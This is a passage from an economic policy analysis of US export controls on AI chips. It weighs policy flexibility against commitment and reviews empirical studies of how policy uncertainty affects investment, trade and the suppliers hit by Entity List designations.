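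The AI industry's growth complicates all of these tests. When spending on chips and data centres is rising fast, a pause may appear only as slower growth, and a jump may have nothing to do with policy. A convincing test would have to compare investment in the same period by companies that depend on the disputed rule to different degrees.

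## When a government gains from being able to change course

Companies lose money when a chip rule may change, but keeping the rule changeable gives the government the option to act later on facts it does not yet have. Whether US chip policy has changed too often depends on how much that option is worth, and on whether the government could keep most of its value while sparing companies some of the loss.

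### Why fixed rules go out of date

Chips improve, so a limit that covers only advanced chips in 2022 covers fairly ordinary ones a few years later. Designers also learn to build products that fall just below the limit. BIS presented its October 2023 rules as closing loopholes in those of 2022, and the press reported that further updates were expected at least once a year, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A company that expects an annual revision can plan for one, although it still has to guess what will change.

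The intelligence available to a government also changes. ABC News reported that the US is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Officials could hardly have written a rule in 2022 with that company in mind. The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the licensing list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

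Governments can also trade controls away. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The remote-access rule came out just before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

Bargaining is a weaker argument for flexibility than it looks, because Beijing will give little for a concession it doesn't expect to last. A government that closed and reopened H20 sales within three months will get less in return for promising to reopen something else. Domestic opposition weakens such a promise further. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Senate Democrats were publicly pressing the president over his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether a later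 Congress or president would honour the deal.

### Why a promise can be worth more than a free hand

The classic argument for commitment comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that chooses the best policy at every date, given what people have already done, can end up worse off than one that sticks to a rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If it could commit to never putting up dams there, nobody would build houses. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government pays for the dams.

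The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose a company can spend 3 to design a chip that meets the current limits and would earn 8 in China. The US government values those sales at 4. Once the chip exists, however, the government can gain 6 by banning it and trading the ban for a concession in another dispute. There is also a 10 per cent chance that intelligence will show, before sales begin, that the chip is dangerous. The government would then lose 20 if the chip were sold.

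| Government's position | Does the company design the chip? | Company's expected gain | Government's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to ban at any time | No | 0 | 0 |
| Bound never to ban | Yes | 5 | 1.6 |
| Bound to ban only if the chip proves dangerous | Yes | 4.2 | 3.6 |

If the government were free to decide later, it would always ban the finished chip, so the company would never design it and there would be nothing to trade. An unconditional promise does better here, but it would be worse than no promise if the chance of danger were above one in six. The conditional promise does better than either of these options.

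A conditional promise works only if the company can tell whether the condition has been met. Anyone can compare a chip's TPP with a published limit, but officials could cite a new classified assessment when their real motive was bargaining, and nobody outside the government could check. Conditional promises therefore suit changes in technology much better than changes in intelligence.

Some officials may regard a chip designed to sit just under the limit as evasion and not want companies to make it. For them, companies' fear of another surprise is useful. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a stricter limit than the published one. Publishing the stricter limit would deter the same chips without wasting companies' design budgets.

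Dani Rodrik's *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (1991) applies the problem to loosening. Many developing countries had opened up their economies and found that private investment did not follow. Rodrik argued that investors doubted the reforms would last, and that even moderate doubt works like a heavy tax. Suppose that moving capital into a newly opened business costs 10 per cent of its value and moving it out again costs 20 per cent. For an investor with a discount rate of 10 per cent, who sees a yearly chance *p* of reversal, the extra yearly return that justifies the move is

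(0.10 + *p*) × 10% + *p* × 20%.

The investor needs an extra 1 per cent a year if the reform is certain to last, but 10 per cent if it has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year. The difference is due entirely to the risk of reversal, since the business is open in both cases.

The January 2026 opening for the H200 was a reform of this kind. By Rodrik's argument, sellers would use it to ship chips they already make but would not design anything new for it. The uncertainty also discourages investment by Chinese chipmakers, who have to consider that Washington may readmit Nvidia before their next factory opens. The United States gains from being unpredictable in this way, but Beijing can cancel that gain by limiting imports itself, as it has done with the H200.

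### Chips that cannot come back and customers who may not

Loosening and tightening are not equally easy to undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how this kind of difference affects public decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that preserves a wild area now can develop it later, but it cannot restore the area once developed. If the government will know more later, the expected benefits of developing now must exceed the costs by some margin to justify it, even if the government does not mind risk. Economists call this margin quasi-option value, the public counterpart of a company's option to wait.

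Delivering a chip, like developing land, is hard to undo. Suppose selling a batch of chips benefits the United States by 30 units if the buyer uses them harmlessly and harms it by 20 if the buyer passes them to the military. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a year's investigation would show which one to expect. Selling now gains 5 units on average. Waiting, and then selling only if the buyer proves harmless, gains 12 on average, even if the chips have aged so much that the sale is worth only 24. The government should therefore wait, even though selling now would also produce a gain on average.

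The argument depends on how irreversible the sale is. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, but a developer can copy and keep a model trained on them. Rentals are easier to reverse, because an operator can cut off a customer in a day. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the government should be more willing to let a given chip be rented than sold. Since November 2026, BIS has reviewed H200 sales to China and large-scale rentals to Chinese companies under the same case-by-case standard. One defence of using the same standard is that overseas data centres may rent out newer chips than Chinese companies can buy.

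The argument also depends on the government learning by waiting. If the government can find out how a buyer behaves only by selling to that buyer, it learns more from a small, monitored sale than from a refusal.

The main reply to Arrow and Fisher is that a refusal may be irreversible as well. A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may rewrite its software for domestic ones and never return, while its orders pay for the domestic supplier's next generation. In the example, let *q* be the chance that a year's refusal loses a customer whom a sale would have kept, and L the lasting damage if it does. Waiting then gains 12 × (1 − *q*) − *q* × L, and selling now is better if

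*q* > 7/(12 + L).

If there is no lasting damage (*L* = 0), *q* has to exceed 58 per cent. That threshold falls to 25 per cent if *L* is 16, and to 10 per cent if *L* is 58.

Much of the disagreement is about *q*, which counts only the customers whom a sale would have kept. If Beijing means to replace American chips whatever Washington does, *q* is close to zero, however many buyers switch. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, would order the Commerce Department to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own AI chips if Chinese companies had access to American designs.

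Delaying sales is the better policy only if waiting brings useful information, the harm from delivered chips is serious and lasting, and most refused customers remain willing to buy later. Selling now is better only if it keeps customers who would otherwise leave, and if the resulting damage to Chinese suppliers outweighs what the chips add to Chinese AI in the meantime. Beijing's insistence that most of the licensed H200s stay outside the mainland weakens the case for selling, since it suggests that Chinese policy limits how far sales can preserve the market.

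Alternating between the two policies works badly on either view. A government can't take back chips delivered while the market was open, and chipmakers may not win back customers they had to refuse while it was closed. Switching back and forth can therefore cause both irreversible harms, unless each switch responds to something the government has learned.

### Making a change cheaper

Several ways of drafting chip rules reduce the cost of reversing them while leaving the government able to change course. They do much less to reduce the cost of the restrictions themselves, which continues after the transition is over.

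| Tool | Loss it reduces | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Stock and contracts that a sudden ban makes worthless | Buyers can stockpile before the rule starts |
| Grandfathering, which keeps existing users under the old rule | Sunk costs of those who relied on that rule | Existing access continues |
| Protection for goods in transit | Shipments that become illegal on the way | A few weeks of deliveries |
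| Published triggers | Guesswork about when a rule will change | Secrecy and room to bargain |
| Expiry dates | Doubt about when the next decision will come | Control over its timing |
| Statute | Sudden changes by the executive | Speed |

The November 2026 rule took effect on publication, so companies can use the 60-day comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to ask BIS to amend the rule but not to delay it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within the 90-day grace period or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule.

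Operators need approval within the 90 days, not just a pending application. Nvidia told ABC News that review and licensing for its H200 sales took more than half a year. If BIS needs as long for data centres, an operator that applied on the first day would still miss the deadline. BIS could have avoided this by letting existing services continue while it considered the operators' applications.

The rule also applies to chips that operators already own. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers changes of use after export, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. An operator in Japan that bought chips to serve local customers would therefore need a licence before renting a large cluster of them to a Chinese customer.

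A government has good reason to give little notice of a ban on chip shipments, because buyers can stockpile chips. Three months' notice of a ban on renting computing power would give a Chinese developer about three more months of use, since rented computing power cannot be stored, but the same notice of a shipment ban would let it buy chips that last for years. The rule broadly follows this logic, with 90 days for existing services but only a conditional 30 days for shipments already under way.

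A government that gains from being able to change course makes less use of published triggers. Operators know from the 12 million TPP threshold when they need a licence. But BIS says only that it "will consider a range of consequences" for countries that tolerate evasion, from import restrictions to a lower standing in the export control system. An operator in the Philippines cannot work out from this how much smuggling would put its country on the list.

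Governments need to withdraw rules as carefully as they introduce them. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it, promising a replacement only "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the year of doubt about the 2023 licence requirement arose partly because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different section of the regulations. BIS could have prevented this doubt with a sentence listing what remained in force.

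Expiry dates help less than they seem to. The Federal Register notice set a fixed end date for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, "absent a future extension". Companies knew when to expect a decision but not what it would be, and Stokey's model predicts a pause in investment in that situation. An expiry date works better if the government must announce its decision some months beforehand.

### What Congress may write into law

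As of 4 December 2026, three chip bills were close to being added to the annual defence authorisation act, but none was law. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures.

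Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates thought the bills were more likely to pass after allegations emerged linking Nvidia's then chief executive to a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Their inclusion in defence legislation is still not certain. A year earlier, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

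One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would address smuggling by requiring companies to track AI chips abroad. Another, the MATCH Act, would address manufacturing by pressing allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Faisal says it would give allies 150 days to align their rules.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would do most to limit reversals. As introduced, it would:

- prohibit licences for China for chips of 21,000 TPP or more, and for data centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that score 4,800 or more;
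- require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS licenses any weaker chip that the bill covers;
- stop BIS from changing these limits until two years after the government sends Congress a strategy on AI competition with China;
- exempt chips that trusted US companies own and run abroad, outside China and other embargoed countries, from the main licence requirements.

BIS could still license the H200, but not a new chip with the same performance. A designer would know in advance that another chip like the H20 was not worth attempting, and so would bear the cost of the restriction rather than the cost of a later reversal.

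However, the April text would begin with a large reversal. It would cancel every existing licence for these chips on the day it became law, with no protection for goods in transit. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress, and the bill sets no deadline for the strategy.

The version for the defence bill is milder in at least one respect, because its ban on the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, would last 18 months instead of the two years proposed earlier (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The sponsor's summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), describes this version as writing the administration's current controls into law and does not mention cancelling licences.

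Apart from the exemption for trusted US companies, these provisions make restrictions harder to reverse but leave permission to sell as easy to withdraw as before. BIS could still refuse an H200 licence that the law allowed it to grant. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the House version would also let Congress block a sale by joint resolution within 30 days. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would rarely succeed, but every sale would take at least a month longer. This suits anyone who accepts Arrow and Fisher's case for caution, but does little for a company that needs to know whether an open market will stay open.

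If the 18-month ban became law in December 2026 and started at once, it would end around June 2028. Congress could change it sooner, since it passes a new defence bill every year.

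## Statistical studies of policy uncertainty

In theory, uncertainty about a rule can slow investment, speed it up or barely affect it, so the size and direction of the effect have to be measured. Economists have done this mostly outside the chip industry, by studying American companies that sell to the government, exporters facing tariff threats, and wind farm developers whose tax credit kept expiring. These studies come closer to measuring the cost of reversals than before-and-after studies of a single restriction do. But a company that invests less when a rule may change could be reacting to the uncertainty or simply expecting a worse rule.

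### Counting uncertainty in newspapers

Researchers can't directly observe how unsure companies are about policy, so they usually use the newspaper index that Baker, Bloom and Davis introduced in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). Each month, Baker, Bloom and Davis search ten large American newspapers for articles that contain "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it published, put the results on a common scale, and average them across newspapers, setting the mean for 1985 to 2009 to 100.

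To check the method, teams of students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. A quarterly index built from their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated index. Political turmoil alone does not move the index much. More than 8,000 articles covered the federal shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1 per cent mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index did not spike.

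Baker and colleagues also build narrower indices, for topics such as health care or financial regulation, by counting only newspaper articles that also contain words related to the topic. A researcher could do the same for chip controls. Such an index would rise both when companies feared a new ban and when they hoped an old one would end, although these expectations can push chip buyers in opposite directions.

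### Companies that depend on the government

Policy uncertainty tends to rise in downturns, when companies would invest less anyway. Downturns can also cause the uncertainty, because governments respond to them by changing policy. Baker and colleagues therefore compare companies within the same quarter. If policy uncertainty reduces investment, companies that rely heavily on government purchases should cut investment more than others when it rises.

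Their data cover 21,636 listed American companies from 1985 to 2012. The index more than doubled between 2006 and 2012. For a company that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, the estimates imply that this increase lowers the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate, and annual employment growth by 4.6 percentage points. Sales show no statistically clear fall, which fits the theory, since a company can keep producing with its existing plant while it delays building another.

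Regulated industries are a closer match for chip companies than government contractors are, because selling to the government is not much like needing a licence from it. Investment fell in both health care and finance when uncertainty about their own regulation rose, but the estimated response was six times as large in health care as in finance. Defence companies showed no clear response to uncertainty about national security policy. These results vary so widely that it would be rash to apply any one industry's figure to chip companies.

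*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) used a news-based index and found that investment falls as policy uncertainty rises, and falls significantly more at companies whose investments are harder to reverse. *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey* (Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo) found the same pattern in Turkish industries with large irreversible investments. Real option theory predicts this pattern, and a general loss of confidence would not obviously produce it. This is not quite proof, because industries with heavy sunk costs, such as steel, often suffer most in ordinary recessions too.

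A study of the whole economy has no unexposed group for comparison, so Baker and colleagues use a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several economic series from their own past and traces what usually follows an unexpected jump in one of them. A jump in policy uncertainty as large as its rise from 2005–06 to 2011–12 is followed by a fall of about 6 per cent in American investment. But when they add a survey of consumer confidence to a similar model, the estimated fall in industrial production shrinks by a third to a half, depending on which series they allow to move first. Much of the apparent effect of uncertainty may therefore come from general pessimism, and the 6 per cent looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

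### Tariffs that might rise

Tariff threats are easier to study because they name particular goods. In *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019) measure them using newspapers, movements in tariff rates, and companies' quarterly calls with investors. In the calls, they count how often tariffs and similar terms appear with words such as "risk". They follow 1,482 American companies in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018. A year after managers began to voice such worries, their company had about 2 per cent less capital than one whose managers had not.

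The share of companies voicing these worries rose from 2.8 per cent in 2017 to 13.2 per cent in 2018. Scaled up, that increase implies a loss of about $23 billion, or 1 per cent of business investment, excluding any effects companies have on one another. Models of the whole economy give a loss of 1 to 2 per cent. A Federal Reserve staff memo from September 2018 estimated the same range from past relationships, but the estimate's margin of error included zero, and the memo found little sign of a fall in the data up to then. These figures all predate the tariff changes of 2025 and 2026.

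Managers may blame tariffs when business is bad for other reasons. Caldara and colleagues get similar results with and without controls for a company's prospects, which makes this explanation less likely. They also compare 42 industries, controlling for the new tariffs each one faced in 2018. The effect of uncertainty remains, and the tariffs have no clear effect. This comparison removes the effect of tariffs already in force, but not the effect of expecting worse ones. An industry certain to face a 25 per cent tariff next year would have no uncertainty about it, but would still have good reason to invest less.

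Their measure based on tariff rates barely rose in 2018 because average tariffs had changed little by then. A count of changes in chip rules would likewise miss threats that governments made but did not carry out.

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, study a US tariff increase that Chinese exporters risked for two decades but that never happened. From 1980 the United States charged Chinese goods the low rates it gave most trading partners, but China's right to those rates was temporary. In the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to revoke it, and the House of Representatives voted three times to do so. In 2000, revocation would have raised the average tariff from 4 per cent to 31 per cent. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 ended the threat. The tariffs that exporters paid hardly changed, so this evidence bears on the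 cost of reversal far more directly than most.

Between 2000 and 2005, Chinese exports to the United States grew faster in industries that had faced larger threatened tariff increases. Handley and Limão estimate that the end of the threat raised exports by about 38 per cent, roughly a third of the growth in those years. The effect appears only in industries where starting to export involves sunk costs. It does not appear in Chinese exports to other countries, where it would also appear if Chinese factories had just become more competitive. Handley and Limão estimate that American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent 13-point tariff cut.

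Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, dispute the timing. The goods facing the largest threatened tariff increases in the 1990s were mostly those that had received the largest tariff cuts in 1980. Trade adjusts slowly, so their fast growth after 2001 could be a late response to the 1980 cuts. Using data from 1974 onward, they find that most of the gap between high-risk and low-risk goods had closed before China joined the World Trade Organization.

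Their account still gives uncertainty a large role, but in earlier years. They estimate what chance of reversal would explain exporters' behaviour each year, and get more than 70 per cent for several years after the 1980 opening, about 10 per cent by the mid-1990s, and about 5 per cent when China joined the WTO. In their model, trade completed a third of its adjustment by 1985, but would have completed 90 per cent if exporters had trusted the new tariffs. These probabilities include the effect of anything else that held back the high-risk goods, so they are weaker evidence than a direct survey of exporters would have been. Chinese subsidies aimed at those goods could also explain the later catch-up, though Alessandria and colleagues know of no direct evidence for them.

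### The wind power tax credit

The closest parallel to chip policy is the production tax credit, an American subsidy for wind power. Since 1992 it has paid wind farm owners for the electricity a farm generates in its first ten years, at a rate of $24 per megawatt-hour in 2018. Congress created the credit with an expiry date and has usually renewed it for a year or two at a time. Until 2012, a wind farm had to be running before the expiry date to qualify. Six times between 1999 and 2014, Congress renewed the credit only after it had expired.

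| Credit expired | Time until Congress renewed it |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | Nearly six months |
| End of 2001 | Just over two months |
| End of 2003 | Nine months |
| End of 2012 | Two days |
| End of 2013 | Eleven months |
| End of 2014 | Eleven months |

Each renewal applied retroactively, so the credit had no formal gap, but some renewals were of little use for planning. In December 2014 Congress extended the credit to projects under construction by the end of that month, which gave developers about two weeks to start building, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* notes.

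Wind installations rose before each deadline and fell after it, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Subsidizing in Spurts*. The largest swing came around the end of 2012. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, counts 174 new projects that year with a capacity of about 13,400 megawatts, more than the industry added from 2001 to 2006 in total. Ten times as many projects opened that December as in an average month since 2001. New capacity fell by 92 per cent in 2013, according to RMI, an American energy research group, and developers installed no large turbines in the second quarter.

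Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argued that such slumps were caused by doubt about the credit's return rather than its absence. Many people in the industry had taken them as proof that wind power could not survive without the subsidy. Most developers signed a contract of about 20 years with a utility before they built, because lenders insisted on it. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. The two sides can agree on 3 cents if the credit is certain, or on 5 cents if it is certain to be gone and the utility values the power that highly. If nobody knows, the lender assumes there will be no credit, so the developer needs 5 cents. The utility refuses to pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the difference if Congress renewed the credit, so both sides wait, however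 valuable the power is.

A contract with two prices, one for each outcome, would remove the problem. According to an earlier version of the study, Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, such contracts did not appear because utilities had not decided what they would do without the credit and did not want regulators or Congress to find out.

Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences. On average, they expected a third as many projects to go ahead if the credit ended permanently. This supports the claim that wind power could survive without the credit, but it weakens the claim that the slumps had nothing to do with the economics of wind, because losing two thirds of projects would be a deep slump. Only 8 to 9 per cent of those invited replied. The mechanism also applies to less of the industry than it once did. In a conference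 abstract, Barradale reports that the share of new capacity under long-term contracts fell from 82 per cent in 1999–2005 to 42 per cent in 2006.

Metcalf, in *Investment in Energy Infrastructure and the Tax Code*, favours the credit itself as the explanation for changes in wind investment. In his regressions, a 10 per cent rise in the after-tax cost of capital for wind farms reduces investment by 10 to 20 per cent, and the credit is a key driver of investment over eighteen years. It is hard to separate the credit's effect from that of uncertainty about its renewal with yearly data, because Congress always brought the credit back. Developers have never known in any year that it had gone for good, so nobody has observed the effect of permanent withdrawal alone.

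The 2013 slump is the most telling case because the credit lapsed for only two days, too short a time to explain a year with almost no new turbines. Stalled contracts are one possible cause, since construction alone takes six to nine months once contracts are in place. The American Clean Power Association's *WSJ op-ed*, which pressed for renewal before the deadline, reported that turbine makers had essentially no orders for 2013. The association had an interest in raising alarm, but the installation figures support its account. Developers had also rushed to finish projects in 2012, leaving few for the following year. The renewed credit required them only to make enough progress by the deadline and gave them two more years to finish, so they had less reason to complete projects in 2013.

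To study the rush, Chen builds a model in which developers weigh the credit they might lose against the better and cheaper turbines they would get by waiting. From the number of projects started, he estimates that developers who started in 2011 to finish in 2012 believed the credit had a 30 per cent chance of renewal. If they had been sure of renewal, 53 per cent fewer projects would have started in 2011, and about 24 per cent more would have started in each year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of wind farms would have been about the same, but they would have produced 8.7 per cent more electricity because turbines improved in the meantime. Chen values the gain to society at $5.9 billion.

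The 30 per cent figure is inferred from behaviour and depends on two assumptions in Chen's model: that investors would have taken any lapse as the end of the credit, and that nobody doubted renewal in the later period he uses as a benchmark. The figure also includes the effects of anything else unusual about 2012. Developers knew that a separate federal grant, worth 30 per cent of a project's cost, was due to end that year, so some of the rush was a response to a loss they knew was coming, not to uncertainty about the credit.

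If he is roughly right, repetition did not weaken the effect, though the switching model of investment suggests it should have. By 2012 Congress had renewed the credit after every expiry for more than a decade, yet developers still acted as though it would probably end. They had a new reason to, because the Republican presidential candidate had promised to let it expire. Investors seem to have judged each deadline more by the politics at the time than by the record of renewals, and companies may treat each change in chip policy the same way.

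### Doubt, expected loss and delay

Most studies do not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a higher expected tariff. For example, an exporter who pays a 4 per cent tariff and sees a 10 per cent chance that it will jump to 31 per cent faces an expected tariff of 6.7 per cent. If the exporter invests less, part of the reason is the higher expected tariff, which would deter investment even if a tariff of 6.7 per cent were certain. Only the rest is due to uncertainty.

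Handley and Limão use their model to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the expected tariff level. Replacing the risky tariff with a certain one at the same average accounts for a large fraction of the gains in trade, and the remainder comes from fixing the tariff below that average. Chen finds that uncertainty accounts for a much smaller share in wind power. Telling developers in advance whether Congress would renew the tax credit, without changing the odds of renewal, would recover only 14 per cent of the loss. The other 86 per cent arises because developers expected a smaller subsidy than they got.

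These results are less contradictory than they look, because Handley and Limão examine removing the risk permanently, while Chen examines only announcing the decision earlier. Handley and Limão's exporters were also holding back, whereas Chen's developers were hurrying. Chen's figures imply that earlier government announcements would have helped much less than a credible promise to renew.

When companies cut back because they fear a policy change that never happens, their losses are a cost of reversal, as with the tariff on Chinese goods and the lapse of the wind credit. If the change takes effect and lasts, they were right to cut back, and most of their losses are a cost of restriction. Losses from a chip company's caution in early 2025 could count as either, depending on what the government did next.

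Postponed investment also looks like lost investment at first. If a company moves a $100 million project from this year to next, a study that ends in December records a loss of $100 million, and one that runs for another year records none. The true cost lies in between, since the company goes without the project for a year. The company-level estimates from 2018 follow firms for only four quarters after the worry begins, which is too short to distinguish a delay from a cancellation. Chen's study covers a longer period and shows that almost all of the swing in wind power came from changes in timing, which were still expensive.

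### What carries over to AI chips

The broad estimates apply poorly to AI chips. The 1 per cent of business investment lost in 2018 and the 6 per cent fall in the American series describe an average company in an ordinary market. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, which should shorten any pause in investment. It also means that if a chip designer gives up a Chinese product, another customer can use the factory capacity. A comparison of exposed and unexposed companies would then count the first company's loss but not the second's gain.

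There are also very few companies to compare. Baker and colleagues studied more than 20,000 companies, whereas two designers account for most of the chips in dispute. Suppliers and data centre operators offer a larger sample, but they depend on many of the same customers, so their results are not independent.

The finding about sunk costs is more likely to hold, because it appears in American companies, Turkish industries and Chinese exporters under quite different kinds of policy. For chip sellers, it deserves more weight than any of the percentages.

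The history of Chinese exports bears most directly on a reopening such as the one for the H200. After 1980 Chinese exporters faced a low tariff, but they doubted it would last and entered the market slowly. They had decades to learn to trust it, and the goods they sold in 1995 were much like those of 1980. A chip is out of date within a few years, so a seller who waits until the permission looks safe may have nothing left to sell under it. Chinese exporters mostly made their sales later, whereas a chip designer could lose them permanently. The size of the effect does not carry over to chips, because a refused licence blocks a sale while a 31 per cent tariff would only raise its price, and because Chinese factories could expand far more easily than chip production can.

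Wind power is the better guide to chip buyers because wind developers also keep what they secure before a deadline. Buyers who hurry get older equipment. American wind farms built in 2014–18 produced 27 per cent more electricity for their rated capacity than those built in 2008–13, whereas Nvidia's H200 scores about three times as high on the TPP measure as the A100, which is roughly four years older. Rushing to buy chips therefore gives up more performance for each year gained. However, a developer short of compute can use an early chip at once and may never get permission to buy the later one. The $5.9 billion loss Chen reports came from an industry that could have waited safely because the credit always returned, while Chinese chip buyers have no assurance that they will be able to buy later.

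## Studies of firms affected by export controls

Few companies sell AI chips, but well over a hundred American companies have lost business because the US government also restricts sales to named foreign customers. Economists have used these cases, along with trade data, to estimate what export controls cost sellers, buyers and companies in other countries. Almost all of their estimates cover the cost of restrictions, and none isolates the cost of policy reversals.

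### What American suppliers lost

BIS keeps several lists of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. Exporters need a licence to sell to anyone on the main list, the Entity List, and BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Another list covers military buyers, and the milder Unverified List covers buyers that BIS has been unable to check.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) gathered the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to these lists. They then used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations. They compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists at the time. The comparison covered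 the three years before and after each listing.

The paper uses an event study to estimate how a listing affects suppliers' share prices. It estimates how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market between 150 and 50 days before the announcement, and counts any later departure from that pattern as the effect of the listing. The sample has 250 cases, involving 156 suppliers, from 2010 to 2022. On average, the shares did 2.5 per cent worse than predicted over the 20 days after the announcement, with most of the fall in the first few days. Results varied widely, and in a quarter of cases the shares did at least 2.4 per cent better than predicted.

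The average fall implies a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier. Multiplying by the 156 suppliers gives the study's total of $130 billion. The suppliers' businesses also changed over the following three years:

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6 per cent |
| Cash flow | Down by 20 per cent of its average |
| Earnings before interest and tax | Down by 25 per cent of their average |
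| Employees | Down 6.6 per cent |
| Total number of customers | Down about 13 per cent |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. They found no significant number of new customers in the United States, and the shares of their customers in Europe and in friendly Asian countries did not rise either. Banks also cut term loans to these suppliers and charged them more.

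Allen (2021), in *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?*, found a similar fall of 2.2 per cent in suppliers' share prices in an event study of US action against companies such as ZTE and Huawei. The fall was larger for suppliers with closer ties to the sanctioned companies, so general bad news about China is less likely to explain it. Because the two studies cover some of the same events, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be. Allen expected share prices to reflect lost revenue, damaged reputations and uncertainty about the supplier's business model, and only that uncertainty could include a cost of reversal.

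A fall in share prices also depends on how long investors expect a restriction to last. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that suppliers' yearly earnings before interest and tax fell by 1.6 per cent of assets, or about $240 million for a supplier of average size. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing that much every year forever would cost $2.4 billion before tax, nearly three times the fall in market value. Investors may have expected the restriction to end, or the supplier to find other customers. But large suppliers may also have lost a smaller share of their earnings than small ones, in which case $240 million is too high. The earnings estimate is also less certain than the revenue estimate.

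Real option theory predicts that firms pause investment while a decision is pending. The result for capital spending is a poor test of this theory because BIS had already decided. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the listings left suppliers' long-term opportunities largely unchanged and mainly forced short-term adjustments, such as cutting jobs. Capital spending also excludes research and development (R&D), where chip designers without factories make most of their investment.

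### Why suppliers dropped other Chinese customers

After BIS listed one of their customers, suppliers also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. The study's coefficients for new Chinese customers, −0.52 and −0.47, imply that suppliers took on 41 and 38 per cent fewer of them. The study reports a fall of 60 to 68 per cent because it leaves out the minus sign when converting the coefficients into percentages.

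Crosignani and colleagues offer two explanations. Suppliers may have feared that another Chinese customer would resell their goods to the listed one, which could make the supplier liable. Business lost to this fear is a cost of restriction, because the risk would remain even if everyone knew the list would never change. Alternatively, the listing may have been a "wake-up call" that BIS might restrict other customers later. Business lost for that reason would be the only part of the study's results that is clearly a cost of reversal.

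The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and others are possible. Its data show when a relationship ended but not which company ended it, so some Chinese customers may have left first because they no longer trusted American suppliers. A supplier that loses its largest Chinese customer may also find that the remaining customers there no longer justify a local sales office.

Evidence from Russia somewhat supports this last explanation. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the 2014 controls on exports to Russia also reduced affected companies' exports of other products and their exports to other countries. A general loss of scale might make an American company sell less elsewhere, but fear of more rules on Russia would not obviously do so.

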